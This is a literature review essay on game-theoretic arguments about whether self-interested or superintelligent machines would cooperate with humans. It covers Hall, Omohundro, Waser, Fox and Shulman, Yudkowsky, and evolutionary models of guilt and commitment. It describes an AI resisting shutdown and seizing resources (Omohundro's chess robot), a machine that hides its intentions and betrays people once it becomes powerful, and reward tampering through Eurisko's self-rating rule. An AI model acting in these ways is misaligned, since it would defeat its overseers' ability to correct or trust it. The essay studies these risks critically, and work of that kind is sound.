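Peter Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable*, denied that a system of mutual advantage must reserve its benefits for contributors. Suppose that membership of a society is worth 3 a round to each able person, and that the rules require each of them to spend 1 a round on people who can never repay it. Anyone who refuses permanently loses all the benefits of membership. Complying brings 2 a round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Refusing brings 3 once. Complying is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more, so self-interested people would support the vulnerable indefinitely, for fear that the others would exclude them. Vanderschraaf worried that such a theory might include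 too much, since the rules could protect almost anything.

That worry shows the weakness of the reply. A society with the same punishments but no duty to the vulnerable is also in equilibrium, and every able member there gets 3 a round instead of 2. Self-interest can hold the generous rule in place once it exists, but the able have no self-interested reason to choose it and a fairly good one to repeal it together.

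## 2000 to 2011: would a self-interested superintelligence cooperate?

Around 2000 a few researchers began to argue that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would treat others well even if nobody had designed it to. Cheating brings short-term gains, they reasoned, but victims retaliate and other partners stay away. An agent that looks far enough ahead will take these consequences into account, so the more intelligent a machine becomes, the more decently it should behave, whatever its goals. If this is right, designers can rely on the machine's self-interest to make it behave morally. The argument relies on instrumental cooperation, and it works only if other agents can make a cheater worse off.

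### Hall's evolving machines

The American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall developed the idea in stages. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he compared human moral codes to languages, in that children are born ready to learn one, and which one they learn depends on where they grow up. Many dealings between people are prisoner's dilemmas, and before modern science people often misjudged the long-term effects of their actions. A group could therefore prosper by following rules that went against its members' individual interests and common sense. Such groups grew, conquered their neighbours or were imitated, and so their rules spread.

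Hall expected machines to evolve consciences in the same way, but slowly and wastefully, with most machine societies dying out first because their members fought one another too much. He preferred to build in a conscience from the start, meaning a faculty that learns the prevailing rules and makes the machine obey them even against its interest. Corporations were his example of powerful agents without a conscience. In his view, nothing in a corporation enforces moral standards beyond the law, which corporations also try to influence. Large corporations plan years ahead, so his example counts somewhat against the idea that foresight alone produces good conduct.

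It is also unclear whether the machines would cooperate with humans. To survive, a society of machines needs its members not to ruin each other, but it could achieve this while treating outsiders badly. Hall saw part of the problem. He warned that special instructions to favour humans would not last, because machines smarter than us would find the loopholes, and that they would quickly discard moral theories rigged for our benefit. He hoped instead for a universal ethics, as valuable to machines as to us. In his theory, the advantages of trade and security do push a society towards including outsiders. But he added that this works only where competition for resources is not too great, and trade requires outsiders with something to sell.

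In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss objected that Hall confused description with prescription and never justified treating a group's dynamism as the test of its morals, which is again the is-ought gap. Voss also complained that Hall condemned self-interest, but the next version of Hall's argument did not condemn it.

### The moral ladder

In a 2006 lecture, also called *Ethics for Machines*, Hall divided an AI into a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and a utility function, which ranks those results. The machine can improve its world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. It can't check its utility function this way, because it can judge new values only by its old ones. Hall therefore looked for traits that would persist however often a machine redesigned itself, so that designers could build in good versions of them from the start.

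One of these traits was self-interest. As long as engineers choose which designs to copy, machines evolve to work better. Once AIs help design their successors, Hall argued, an AI that promotes its own ideas will have an advantage over one that promotes ours, so selection will favour self-interest. He did not think this was necessarily bad, because an agent that cares what happens to it has a reason not to provoke others.

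Hall also argued that self-interest could lead to morality. Axelrod had also studied how a population of programs changes when the successful ones leave more copies. According to Hall, the program that emerges is often slightly nicer than the population around it, while a much nicer one would be "eaten alive". Once the slightly nicer program has spread, an even nicer one can succeed, a process Hall called the moral ladder.

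Under the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a small group of cooperators can establish itself among defectors if its members meet each other often enough. Suppose everyone in a population always defects and the discount factor is 0.9. Two defectors who meet get 10 each over the whole match. A lone tit for tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for a discounted total of 9, so it does worse than the defectors. Two tit for tat players who meet get 30 each. While tit for tat players are rare, they do better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of their matches is with each other.

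An AI that had read about this wouldn't need to learn it by trial and error. It could also find partners more easily than people do. Hall suggested that it publish the source code of its utility function, which would let other AIs check its goals without learning everything it knew.

It is less clear that the ladder continues upwards. Defectors can spread again when too many players cooperate unconditionally, and most of the leading programs in Knight and colleagues' largest field cooperated with each other but exploited weaker ones. A machine could likewise cooperate with other machines while exploiting us. Publishing its utility function would not prevent this. Code showing that a machine cooperates only because it benefits would reassure partners who can make cooperation beneficial, but would give everyone else reason to worry about being exploited.

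### The horizon effect

Hall's other main argument came from computer chess. An early program that looked only a few moves ahead might take a pawn with its queen because its search stopped just before the move that would lose the queen. Programmers called this the horizon effect. Hall thought cheats make a similar mistake, because among highly intelligent agents somebody will probably discover the cheating. He argued that the further ahead a machine plans, the more reason it has to be honest, and that even a machine that cannot predict the particular consequences can learn that honesty is usually the best policy.

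A small calculation supports him. Suppose the victim notices each act of cheating with probability d and, having noticed, defects for good. Cheating once gains the machine 2 now, since it gets 5 instead of 3. With probability d, it then loses 2 in every later round, since it gets 1 instead of 3. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Honesty is at least as good when

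d × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, and so d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.5, only certain detection deters the machine. At δ = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough, and at δ = 0.99, about one in a hundred. A patient machine therefore has a reason to be honest even if it would usually get away with cheating. But the deterrent is the loss of 2 a round, and the machine only faces that loss if the victim has something to withhold.

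Hall ended his lecture by predicting that in 50 years AIs might be the only really moral creatures, and that we would have to learn our morals from them. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he contrasted this with the fear that a psychopathic AI would suddenly reach a superhuman level and dominate everyone. He argued that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that machines free of our animal heritage should go further. Human moral progress is weak evidence about machines because, so far as it has happened, it took place among beings of roughly similar strength who already had some sympathy for one another.

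### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a much darker prediction. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would improve its play, and to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone gave it a different one. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in almost any advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers counteracted them.

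The robot takes other people's resources because they are useful for chess and none of its goals counts against taking them, not out of malice or selfishness in the ordinary sense. Omohundro concluded that AIs without goals that weigh against such behavior would probably pursue resources the way human sociopaths do.

The drive to protect one's goals follows from Hall's own point that a machine judges new values by its old ones, and it weighs against his hope for moral growth. A machine that cares only about chess will reject a proposal to care about people as well. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge if it could show this desire to its opponents and so deter them from attacking. Like Gauthier's commitments, this desire is adopted for its effect on others, and it requires opponents who are worth deterring.

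Omohundro also worked on how to stabilise cooperation. He noted that human societies use property rights and human rights to turn the pursuit of resources towards useful ends. Omohundro (2011) described a plan for AI on the website where he posted the slides of his *Singularity Summit Australia Talk*. The first safe AI systems would help to design a more powerful and secure computing infrastructure, which would probably include a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious systems. The early systems would also model human values, analyse the games that arise between people and AIs, and design social contracts that lead to cooperative equilibria. Under this plan, designers have to arrange for good conduct rather than rely on intelligence to produce it, and the immune system provides the threat of punishment that a single human could not.

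### Waser's argument from foresight

Mark Waser, another American AI researcher, thought that Omohundro's sociopath was short-sighted. He argued in 2008 that an agent with enough foresight would see that ignoring others ends badly. Most goals are easier to reach with other agents' help than against their opposition, and an agent that disregards everyone else's goals gives them all a reason to obstruct it. Waser therefore expected intelligent, goal-driven agents to tend towards ethical conduct. (He also went on to design a motivational system for machines around cooperation.)

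This is a fair answer for the kind of sociopath who lies and steals until nobody will deal with him. But foresight gives an agent this reason to restrain itself only if others are able to obstruct it. Waser's argument therefore has to assume that others have that power, as well as that the agent is intelligent enough to foresee the consequences of its actions. The assumption about power is most doubtful when the agent is a superintelligence.

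### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder to humans. The machine might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. These correspond closely to instrumental, committed and intrinsic cooperation. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design and the right preconditions. Their conclusion is narrower than Omohundro's, since they argued only that kindness does not follow from intelligence and left open whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

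**Instrumental reasons.** According to Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Fox argued that instrumental reasons for kindness are not enough. An agent that is kind for the sake of its other goals is kind because others can monitor, punish and reward it, and we may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. *Benevolence*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry that Fox helped write, makes the stronger claim that kindness to humans is useful to an AI only when humans are roughly as powerful as it is.

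A much more powerful party still has reason to cooperate if it can't get what it wants without the weaker party's willing help. A dictator, for example, has good reason to treat his surgeon well. But his restraint lasts only until he finds another surgeon, and a superintelligence might be able to build replacements for the people it needs.

**Lasting dispositions.** Gauthier's constrained maximiser is the obvious model, but people would have to be able to tell such a machine from an impostor. A superintelligence could probably judge our dispositions much better than we could judge its own. Gauthier uses q for the chance that an honest party fails to recognise a dishonest one, and when q is high, honesty is a poor strategy. The machine would also have to want us as partners.

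People sometimes begin by helping others for their own advantage and come to care about helping for its own sake, an idea that the LessWrong entry traces to Immanuel Kant. The entry argues that a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because new goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. This reasoning assumes that the machine can foresee and prevent changes in its own values. People generally can't, and a machine that learns might not be able to either. But an unplanned change could go in any direction, and nothing in the argument suggests that it would probably be toward kindness.

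**Valuing human welfare.** According to Cannon's report, Fox argued that neither simple nor complex goals necessarily lead to benevolence, so even a very intelligent machine might not discover that human welfare matters. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, soon turned a similar claim into a general principle, the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

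A reasonable objection to the thesis is that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so it would be odd if a far more intelligent being could not. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) considers two versions of this objection. The first holds that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. The second combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Dung rejects both and expects that a superintelligence with bad final goals would usually keep them, however good it is at moral judgement. It could know that people call an action wrong, and why, but treat this only as a fact about people.

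The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it is little guide to which goals a particular machine will have. Dung gives tentative reasons to think it would also hold for systems built with methods close to present-day machine learning. But Hall and Waser claimed that good conduct would follow from intelligence and foresight whatever the machine's goals were, so even one feasible kind of intelligent, far-sighted and indifferent machine is enough to refute them.

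### When the machine can do without us

A variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes the objection from power more precise. Let X be what the machine gets in each round once cooperation has ended. In the standard game X is 1, because the partner's defection hurts. A more powerful machine loses less, so its X is higher. With X in place of the 1 for mutual defection, the threshold for cooperation becomes

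δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − X).

| X, the machine's payoff per round after cooperation ends | Lowest discount factor at which it cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | none below 1 |

These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows what X would be for a real machine, but they show the limits of Hall's horizon effect. While X is below 3, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cooperate. Once X is above 3, even an impatient machine would betray us for the immediate gain, and planning ahead makes betrayal more attractive because the machine would also do better in the years without us. If X is 4, betrayal beats cooperation by 3 at a discount factor of 0.5 (9 against 6) and by 11 at a discount factor of 0.9 (41 against 30).

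A machine's power may also grow during the game. Suppose that X is 1 for the first ten rounds and 4 from the eleventh onwards, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the machine knows this but its human partners do not. The machine's best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If it defected in the ninth, it would receive only 1 in the tenth. Its partners could not predict the defection from the nine rounds of cooperation before it. If they knew when X would rise, they would have no reason to cooperate in the tenth round either, and cooperation would unravel from there, as it does in a game with a known last round.

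Once X exceeds 3, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the machine prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Peace is still possible, but on worse terms for the humans. Suppose X is 3.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the humans always cooperate while the machine defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. At the start of an even round, the machine does better by keeping to this pattern, which is worth about 39.5 to it, than by breaking it, which is worth 36.5. The machine averages 4 a round and the humans 1.5, so the humans do better to accept if open conflict would leave them with 1 or less. This is an equilibrium, and the machine is in a sense cooperating, but the arrangement is better described as tribute. If X rises to 4, the machine no longer has enough incentive to keep to the pattern.

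The model also suggests that keeping X down requires either that people keep something the machine cannot take or replace, or that someone else be able to punish it, as Omohundro's immune system would. Economists have since looked for other reasons why a stronger party might not take everything. For example, Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, presents a model in which an acquisitive superintelligence refrains from full predation under fairly weak conditions.

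Hall's 2000 essay also mentions a rule that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge credited to the statistician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Hall noted that nobody had been able to find it in Good's writings. A machine that expected to meet a stronger one might follow this rule in the hope of similar treatment, but that would serve its interests only if the stronger machine knew how it had treated us and rewarded it accordingly. A machine that expected to remain the strongest would have no such reason to follow the rule. Hall doubted that anyone could derive such rules from pure logic.

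### Would a diversity of minds protect humans?

Waser answered Fox and Shulman in 2011 with the paper *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*. He objected that their definition of intelligence excluded the choice of goals, so a machine with an evil goal would obviously not be benevolent. He used "wise" to describe an agent that chooses the goal of fulfilling as many goals as possible. This nearly makes benevolence part of the definition of wisdom, and it does not explain why a self-interested machine would become wise.

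His more substantial reply is that a diversity of minds stays useful even to the strongest agent. Minds with different histories notice different things and make different mistakes. An agent that destroys or enslaves the others loses discoveries it might never have made alone, and it can't know in advance which ones. If this is right, the strongest agent would always lose something by ending cooperation, and X stays lower than its strength alone would suggest.

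Suppose a machine that seized everything would get 3.2 a round, less 0.7 for the ideas it would no longer receive from others. X is then 2.5, and the machine cooperates if its discount factor is 0.8 or more. But if it can build a varied population of its own minds, and these recover a net 0.6 of the lost 0.7, X rises to 3.1 and no discount factor is high enough to make it cooperate. The machine still benefits as much from diversity, but humans no longer provide it.

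To protect humans in particular, the argument would have to show that we contribute something the machine could not get more easily by using our land and energy for other minds. That may be true for a while. Human beings are the product of a long evolutionary history that would be hard to reproduce, and a machine curious about minds might value us for it. But it would not need eight billion of us for that, and recordings might be enough. The economists' principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, does not solve this problem. It compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a sufficiently strong machine could also take what we have.

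Being useful also doesn't guarantee decent treatment. People keep billions of laying hens because they are useful, but few of us would want to live as one. Waser could reply that frightened or captive minds produce fewer new ideas than free ones, which is somewhat plausible. He could also point out that extinction is irreversible, so a machine unsure of its future needs should hesitate before destroying anything it cannot rebuild. This is probably the argument's best self-interested reason for sparing humanity, though the machine could satisfy it by keeping humans in a small, well-guarded reserve.

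## 2009 to 2017: building cooperation into a machine's motives

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) still maintained that the value of diverse minds would eventually make any intelligence sociable, even one that nobody could threaten. He conceded that this was far from a consensus, and that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wanted a safeguard that did not depend on the machine's reasoning. He argued that people behave well mainly because of their moral sense, and that most restrain themselves most of the time, often when nobody is there to make them. A machine could have a motivational system with the same effect, which would make its cooperation intrinsic.

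### From a top goal down to guilt

Waser developed the design in papers published between 2009 and 2016. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) describes a hierarchy that runs from an abstract, unchanging top goal down to reflexive sensations and emotions. The lower layers should keep the machine's behaviour roughly correct even when it is immature, uncertain, malfunctioning or being sabotaged.

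In 2010 Waser described the top goal only as one that is best for everyone, including the machines. By 2014 he had settled on an earlier wording of Haidt's definition of morality: "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Waser turned Haidt's description of what moral systems do into an instruction. He answered the is-ought gap by arguing that an agent with a goal has a reason to do whatever serves it. On this view, the goal determines what the machine ought to do, but the designers still have to choose the goal.

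Beneath the top goal are seven instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve almost anything else it wants:

- self-improvement
- rationality and integrity
- preventing fraud, including "counterfeit utility" (presumably satisfaction without any real achievement behind it)
- survival
- efficiency in getting and using resources
- community
- reproduction

Emotions such as guilt and shame are at the bottom, and the machine cannot alter them. Waser thought that consequences are what ultimately matter, but that no agent can predict them reliably, so it must often follow fixed rules instead. He also distrusted reasoning, because humans evolved to deceive themselves so that they could cheat more convincingly, and they are good at finding arguments for what they already want to do. The machine's emotions should therefore be able to overrule its calculations. If it calculated that a small theft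 would benefit everyone, it would still feel too guilty to steal. This would prevent harm if the calculation were wrong, but the benefit would be lost if it were right.

### Scoring an action

Waser proposed to measure how moral an action is by its effect on other agents' instrumental goals. He gave no worked scores, so this example uses illustrative ones. A machine that irrigates a farm shares a water pipe with a neighbour. It can secretly take some of the neighbour's water, keep to its own share, or keep to its share and tell the neighbour about a leak. Each effect on the neighbour's goals gets a score from −3 to +3, and unchanged goals are left out.

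| The neighbour's goal | Taking water secretly | Keeping to its share | Reporting the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency with resources | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| Preventing fraud | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Community | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **0** | **+3** |

The table omits the machine's own harvest because the measure counts only effects on others. To combine rules with consequences, Waser also wanted to score types of action by their average effect. If taking things secretly averages −5, the machine starts from −5 whenever it evaluates such an act, then checks whether the result could justify it.

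One problem is that adding up gains and losses can justify theft. If the stolen water would help three other farms by 3 each, the theft scores +2, and the machine should steal from its neighbour. Waser hoped to find a way to quantify justice later, which might rule this out. Somebody also has to decide how much survival counts against community. Waser saw it as an advantage that his method could model the moralities of different political groups, presumably by weighting the goals differently, but a designer would still have to choose which morality to build.

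In a single prisoner's dilemma, a machine that followed only this measure would always cooperate, because cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 0 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 1 if the other defects. The machine would therefore get 0 against every defector. His forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* gives a rule that also counts the agent's own goals. An agent should not be selfish, should not be short-sighted or "over-optimize", and should promote all conscious and willed goals, its own and others' equally. An agent that counts both players' payoffs equally still cooperates with a defector in a single round. The post proposes that the community punish unethical members, if only by withholding help, which again works only on members who need the help.

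One reader replied to *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* that it was too confused to program an AI with, and that its warning against over-optimising seemed to rule out improvements that should be made. The first objection is fair. The goals read well as advice to a person, who already knows roughly what selfishness is, but a program would need a definition.

### Why the machine must not edit its conscience

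It may be easier for a machine that scores its own conduct to change the score than to improve its conduct. Waser cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and rated each one's worth. One rule quickly reached a rating of 999, almost the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Because the rules could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, he finally protected a small part of it from them. Another rule called for eliminating every rule a machine had invented, but fortunately it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

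Waser's unalterable emotions serve the same purpose as Lenat's protected code. This kind of protection worked against Eurisko, but a much more capable machine would have other ways around it, such as building a successor that feels no guilt or persuading an engineer to remove the guilt. In 2013 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the wider problem of machines tampering with their own rewards. He concluded that nobody had solved it for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to tamper.

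Omohundro argued that an agent protects its goals, so a machine has a reason to keep its conscience in working order if avoiding guilt is one of those goals. But if guilt only gets in the way of its goals, the machine has a reason to get rid of it, much as people sometimes drink to quiet a guilty conscience. Waser designed the machine's emotions to overrule its reasoning, which suggests that the two will often conflict.

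One of his unbreakable emotional rules is that no self should want to be without peer. He thought that individuals with unmatched power, efficiency, size or speed cause a community far more trouble than they are worth, and gave as examples huge corporations and governments in the hands of a selfish few. Instrumental cooperation fails when a machine can do at least as well without us. A machine that followed this rule would try not to reach that position, even if this meant turning down computers that would serve its other goals.

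The rule doesn't specify who the peers should be. Two evenly matched machines could both obey it while colluding against everyone else, and a single machine could obey it by building an equal. A rival without the rule could also overtake the machines that have it.

### The Independent Core Observer Model

In 2016 Waser and David Kelley proposed implementing such a motivational system in software using the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM). Kelley (2016) wrote in *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence* that the research programme behind ICOM aimed to create a system with subjective experiences and emotion-driven motivation. ICOM represents emotion as eight numbers and keeps two sets of them, one for a conscious state and one for a subconscious state. New input changes the numbers, and a hierarchy of needs helps determine how much the input matters.

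Waser and Kelley reported a trial in which the system, after a period of isolation, came to "enjoy" painful input. In a system like this, enjoyment means that the numbers representing pleasant emotions go up, which is not evidence that anything felt pleasure. The result is still a problem for Waser, because he wanted emotions that stay the same whatever the machine experiences. If isolation can make pain attractive, some other experience might make guilt attractive too.

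Nobody reported testing how the system behaves towards others, which mattered most. Waser and Kelley did not have it play a prisoner's dilemma or any other game, against people or programs, so there is no evidence that its emotions would stop it from cheating when cheating would benefit it. They also did not let it try to remove those emotions. Waser's moral measure remained a proposal too.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

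Waser contrasted his design with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" to mean advanced systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky thought designers should assume that nobody can constrain such a system by force, and that any solution that relies on the system being stupid or misinformed will eventually fail. He therefore rejected sealing off the goal system as a long-term solution, whereas Waser proposed something similar to sealing off for the emotions. In Yudkowsky's design, friendliness is the only top-level goal and every other goal serves it, so the machine has no reason to get around it.

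Yudkowsky also worried about mistakes by the programmers. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Ideally, a machine would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. If a machine's emotions cannot be altered, any mistake its programmers made in them is permanent.

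Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the machine should act on what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, to the extent that our wishes would then agree.

Waser objected first that a single top goal is fragile. It works only if the goal doesn't contradict itself and is never replaced, whether by accident or malice. His own design also has a single top goal, but its emotions are meant to keep the machine's conduct tolerable if that goal fails. He also thought it too dangerous to rely on one kind of mind, even if its goal were perfectly protected.

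They also disagreed about how well we can predict a machine's behaviour. Yudkowsky held that the range of possible minds is so large that we can't reliably say what a nonhuman one would want. Waser replied that far fewer designs would be stable, and that designers should stay close to human minds because we know those best. He warned that this approach might also lead us to overlook risks that humans are protected from, such as the risks of being able to rewrite oneself completely.

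Waser's moral objection was that Yudkowsky put human needs before those of machines, and would sacrifice any number of other civilisations to save humanity. He called this selfish, and thought that a reputation for selfishness would put humanity in more danger. He wanted the wishes of every "self" to count, whatever it is made of. If machines have no interests that matter morally, ranking human needs above theirs wrongs nobody, though the point about other civilisations would remain.

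Yudkowsky had good reason to be wary of short definitions of friendliness. A sceptic can always describe a machine that follows the wording and causes a catastrophe, such as one that turns the solar system into computers to solve a famous mathematical problem. The story alarms listeners because they know more about friendliness than the definition contains. Haidt's definition has the same weakness. A machine with that definition as its top goal might build a police state with cameras in every room, since such a state could suppress selfishness and keep people cooperating.

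In his forum post, Waser claimed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge on his own principles. If he is right, Yudkowsky's procedure would arrive at those principles anyway. If he is wrong, building them in directly would commit the machine to something that people would reject on reflection. This favours Yudkowsky's procedure, provided that someone can carry it out. Waser doubted that anyone could, and pointed out that Yudkowsky was not sure that people's wishes would agree.

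### Motives that change the game

Kathryn Merrick and Kamran Shafi, of the University of New South Wales in Canberra, took a simpler approach that they could simulate. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, gave each agent a favourite size of payoff. The further an outcome is from the favourite, the less the agent values it:

perceived value = highest payoff in the game − distance between the actual payoff and the favourite.

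Psychologists distinguish motives for power, achievement and affiliation, meaning the wish for good relations with others. Merrick and Shafi associated these with high, moderate and low favourites respectively. With the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and favourites of 4.5, 3.5 and 0.25, the agents see the game like this:

| Outcome for the agent (actual payoff) | Power | Achievement | Affiliation |
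|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator (5) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Both cooperate (3) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Both defect (1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Cooperates against a defector (0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.75 |

The power-motivated agent still sees a prisoner's dilemma and defects. For the achievement-motivated agent, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which it cooperates if it thinks the other agent is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The affiliation-motivated agent gets more of what it values by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

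Merrick and Shafi simulated a hundred pairs of agents, each pair playing thirty games in a row, with payoffs between 1 and 4. The agents began with random tendencies to cooperate and shifted towards whichever action brought them more perceived value. When both agents favoured the highest payoff, every pair ended up in mutual defection. When they favoured somewhat lower payoffs, some pairs settled on cooperation and others on defection, depending on their initial tendencies. Cooperation became more common as the favoured payoffs fell, and every pair cooperated when these were near the bottom of the range. An agent that favoured a payoff of 3.9 exploited one that favoured 1.1, which Merrick and Shafi call a martyr.

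Some evidence from human behaviour supports the model. Merrick and Shafi cite a 1968 experiment in which Kenneth Terhune sorted people by motive and had them play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After both players had cooperated in the first round, achievement-motivated pairs cooperated in 46.8 per cent of later rounds and power-motivated pairs in 9.4 per cent. The model gives the same ordering, but Merrick and Shafi did not fit it to these numbers.

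The model is a flawed basis for cooperative machines because the affiliation-motivated agent seeks a small payoff for itself, with no concern for its partner. Its favourite outcome in the table is to be exploited. In Chicken, where a crash brings the lowest payoff, two such agents can therefore settle on driving straight at each other, and some of the simulated pairs did. A machine that added the other driver's payoff to its own would never do this, because it would value a crash at 0 and every other outcome at 6. Before giving a machine a motive that produces cooperation in one game, a designer should check what it does in others.

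### Commitments and apologies that evolve

Traits that a designer installs may not last if machines without them do better. The computer scientists The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira studied this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population. *Evolutionary Machine Ethics* surveys several years of such models, which they built with various colleagues. Han and Pereira treat emotions such as guilt as strategies that carry a payoff penalty, and do not claim that the agents feel anything.

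In their models of commitment, an agent proposes an agreement to cooperate before the game and pays to arrange it. A partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. If the arrangement costs 0.5 and the compensation is 2.5, then under the standard payoffs a partner who accepts and defects gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. The proposer gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 when the partner cooperates.

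But an agent that honours agreements and never proposes any gets the full 3. Such agents can displace proposers until too few remain to keep cooperation going. Han and Pereira found that cooperation rises if the partners share the cost, which here would leave both with 2.75. Having a central institution arrange everyone's agreements works better than leaving them to individual proposers. Raising the compensation beyond roughly the cost of the arrangement plus the benefit of cooperation brings no further improvement, so the penalties need not be extreme. If the arrangement costs too much relative to that benefit, as a legal contract for sharing a cake would, free-riders win.

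These agents don't need the visible dispositions Gauthier's argument required, because the agreement penalizes defection whatever the partner is like. Han and Pereira found that when agents can read each other's intentions accurately and with confidence, they do better to rely on that than to spend resources on an agreement. Agreements also reduce how much punishment cooperation needs. But someone has to collect the compensation, and no one could collect it from a machine too powerful to punish.

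Mistakes disrupt long relationships, as they do between two copies of tit for tat. In one of the models, an agent that defects by accident apologises by paying its partner, and the two carry on. A population of only such agents can cooperate perfectly, but it is vulnerable to agents that accept apologies and never make them. These agents keep apology from achieving much unless the players have committed beforehand.

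If an agent loses only 1 point by apologising, it can defect and apologise in every round and get 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than the 3 for cooperating. If it loses 2.5 points, the same behaviour brings only 2.5. Han and Pereira's general condition is that an agent must lose more by apologising than it gives up by cooperating, which here is 2 points. Below that threshold, agents that continually defect and apologise take over, and there is less cooperation than if everyone took revenge by defecting for the rest of the relationship. Above it, apology and forgiveness produce more cooperation than revenge does, provided that apologising doesn't take away too many points.

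### When guilt survives

Guilt is a penalty that an agent imposes on itself, unlike an apology, which is made to the victim. In the model by Pereira, Han and colleagues, each agent counts its own transgressions. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent punishes itself and changes its behaviour.

Defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3. If guilt costs the agent g, defecting is worth 5 − g, so any g above 2 removes the gain:

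| Cost of guilt, g | Defecting against a cooperator, 5 − g | Cooperating with a cooperator | Defecting against a defector, 1 − g | Cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

As the last two columns show, an agent with g = 2.5 that feels guilty about every defection would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return. It therefore cooperates unconditionally, and any agent without guilt can get 5 by defecting against it.

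Agents that feel guilt regardless of what their partners do fail in an evolving population, because agents that always defect and feel no guilt earn more from every partner. Han and Pereira report the same result from their repeated games, where guiltless agents easily dominate those that atone unconditionally.

Guilt can survive if it is conditional. In the version that worked, an agent atones only when a partner who has defected atones too. As a simplified illustration, suppose guilt-prone agents cooperate with each other, earning 3 each, and defect without remorse against the guiltless, earning 1. If a share x of the population is guilt-prone, these agents average 1 + 2x, while the guiltless get 1 from everyone. Guilt-prone agents therefore do better as soon as there are a few of them, assuming they recognise one another without error. An agent that could fake remorse at little loss to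 itself would bring back Gauthier's problem with impostors.

These results come from simple strategies in small abstract games, and the survey mostly reports which strategies win, seldom by how much. They are encouraging for machines that deal with one another as equals, because they suggest that a capacity for guilt could persist without an outside authority. But Waser wanted guilt to restrain a machine so strong that its victims can do nothing to it. Such guilt would have to work regardless of what others do or feel, and this unconditional kind disappears in the simulations. Designers could still install it, but they would have to maintain it against competition from machines that lack it.

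## 2016 to 2024: reward functions that count other agents' payoffs

Han and Pereira tested whether guilt would survive evolutionary competition. A designer can avoid that competition, at least at first, by building guilt into the reward an agent learns from.

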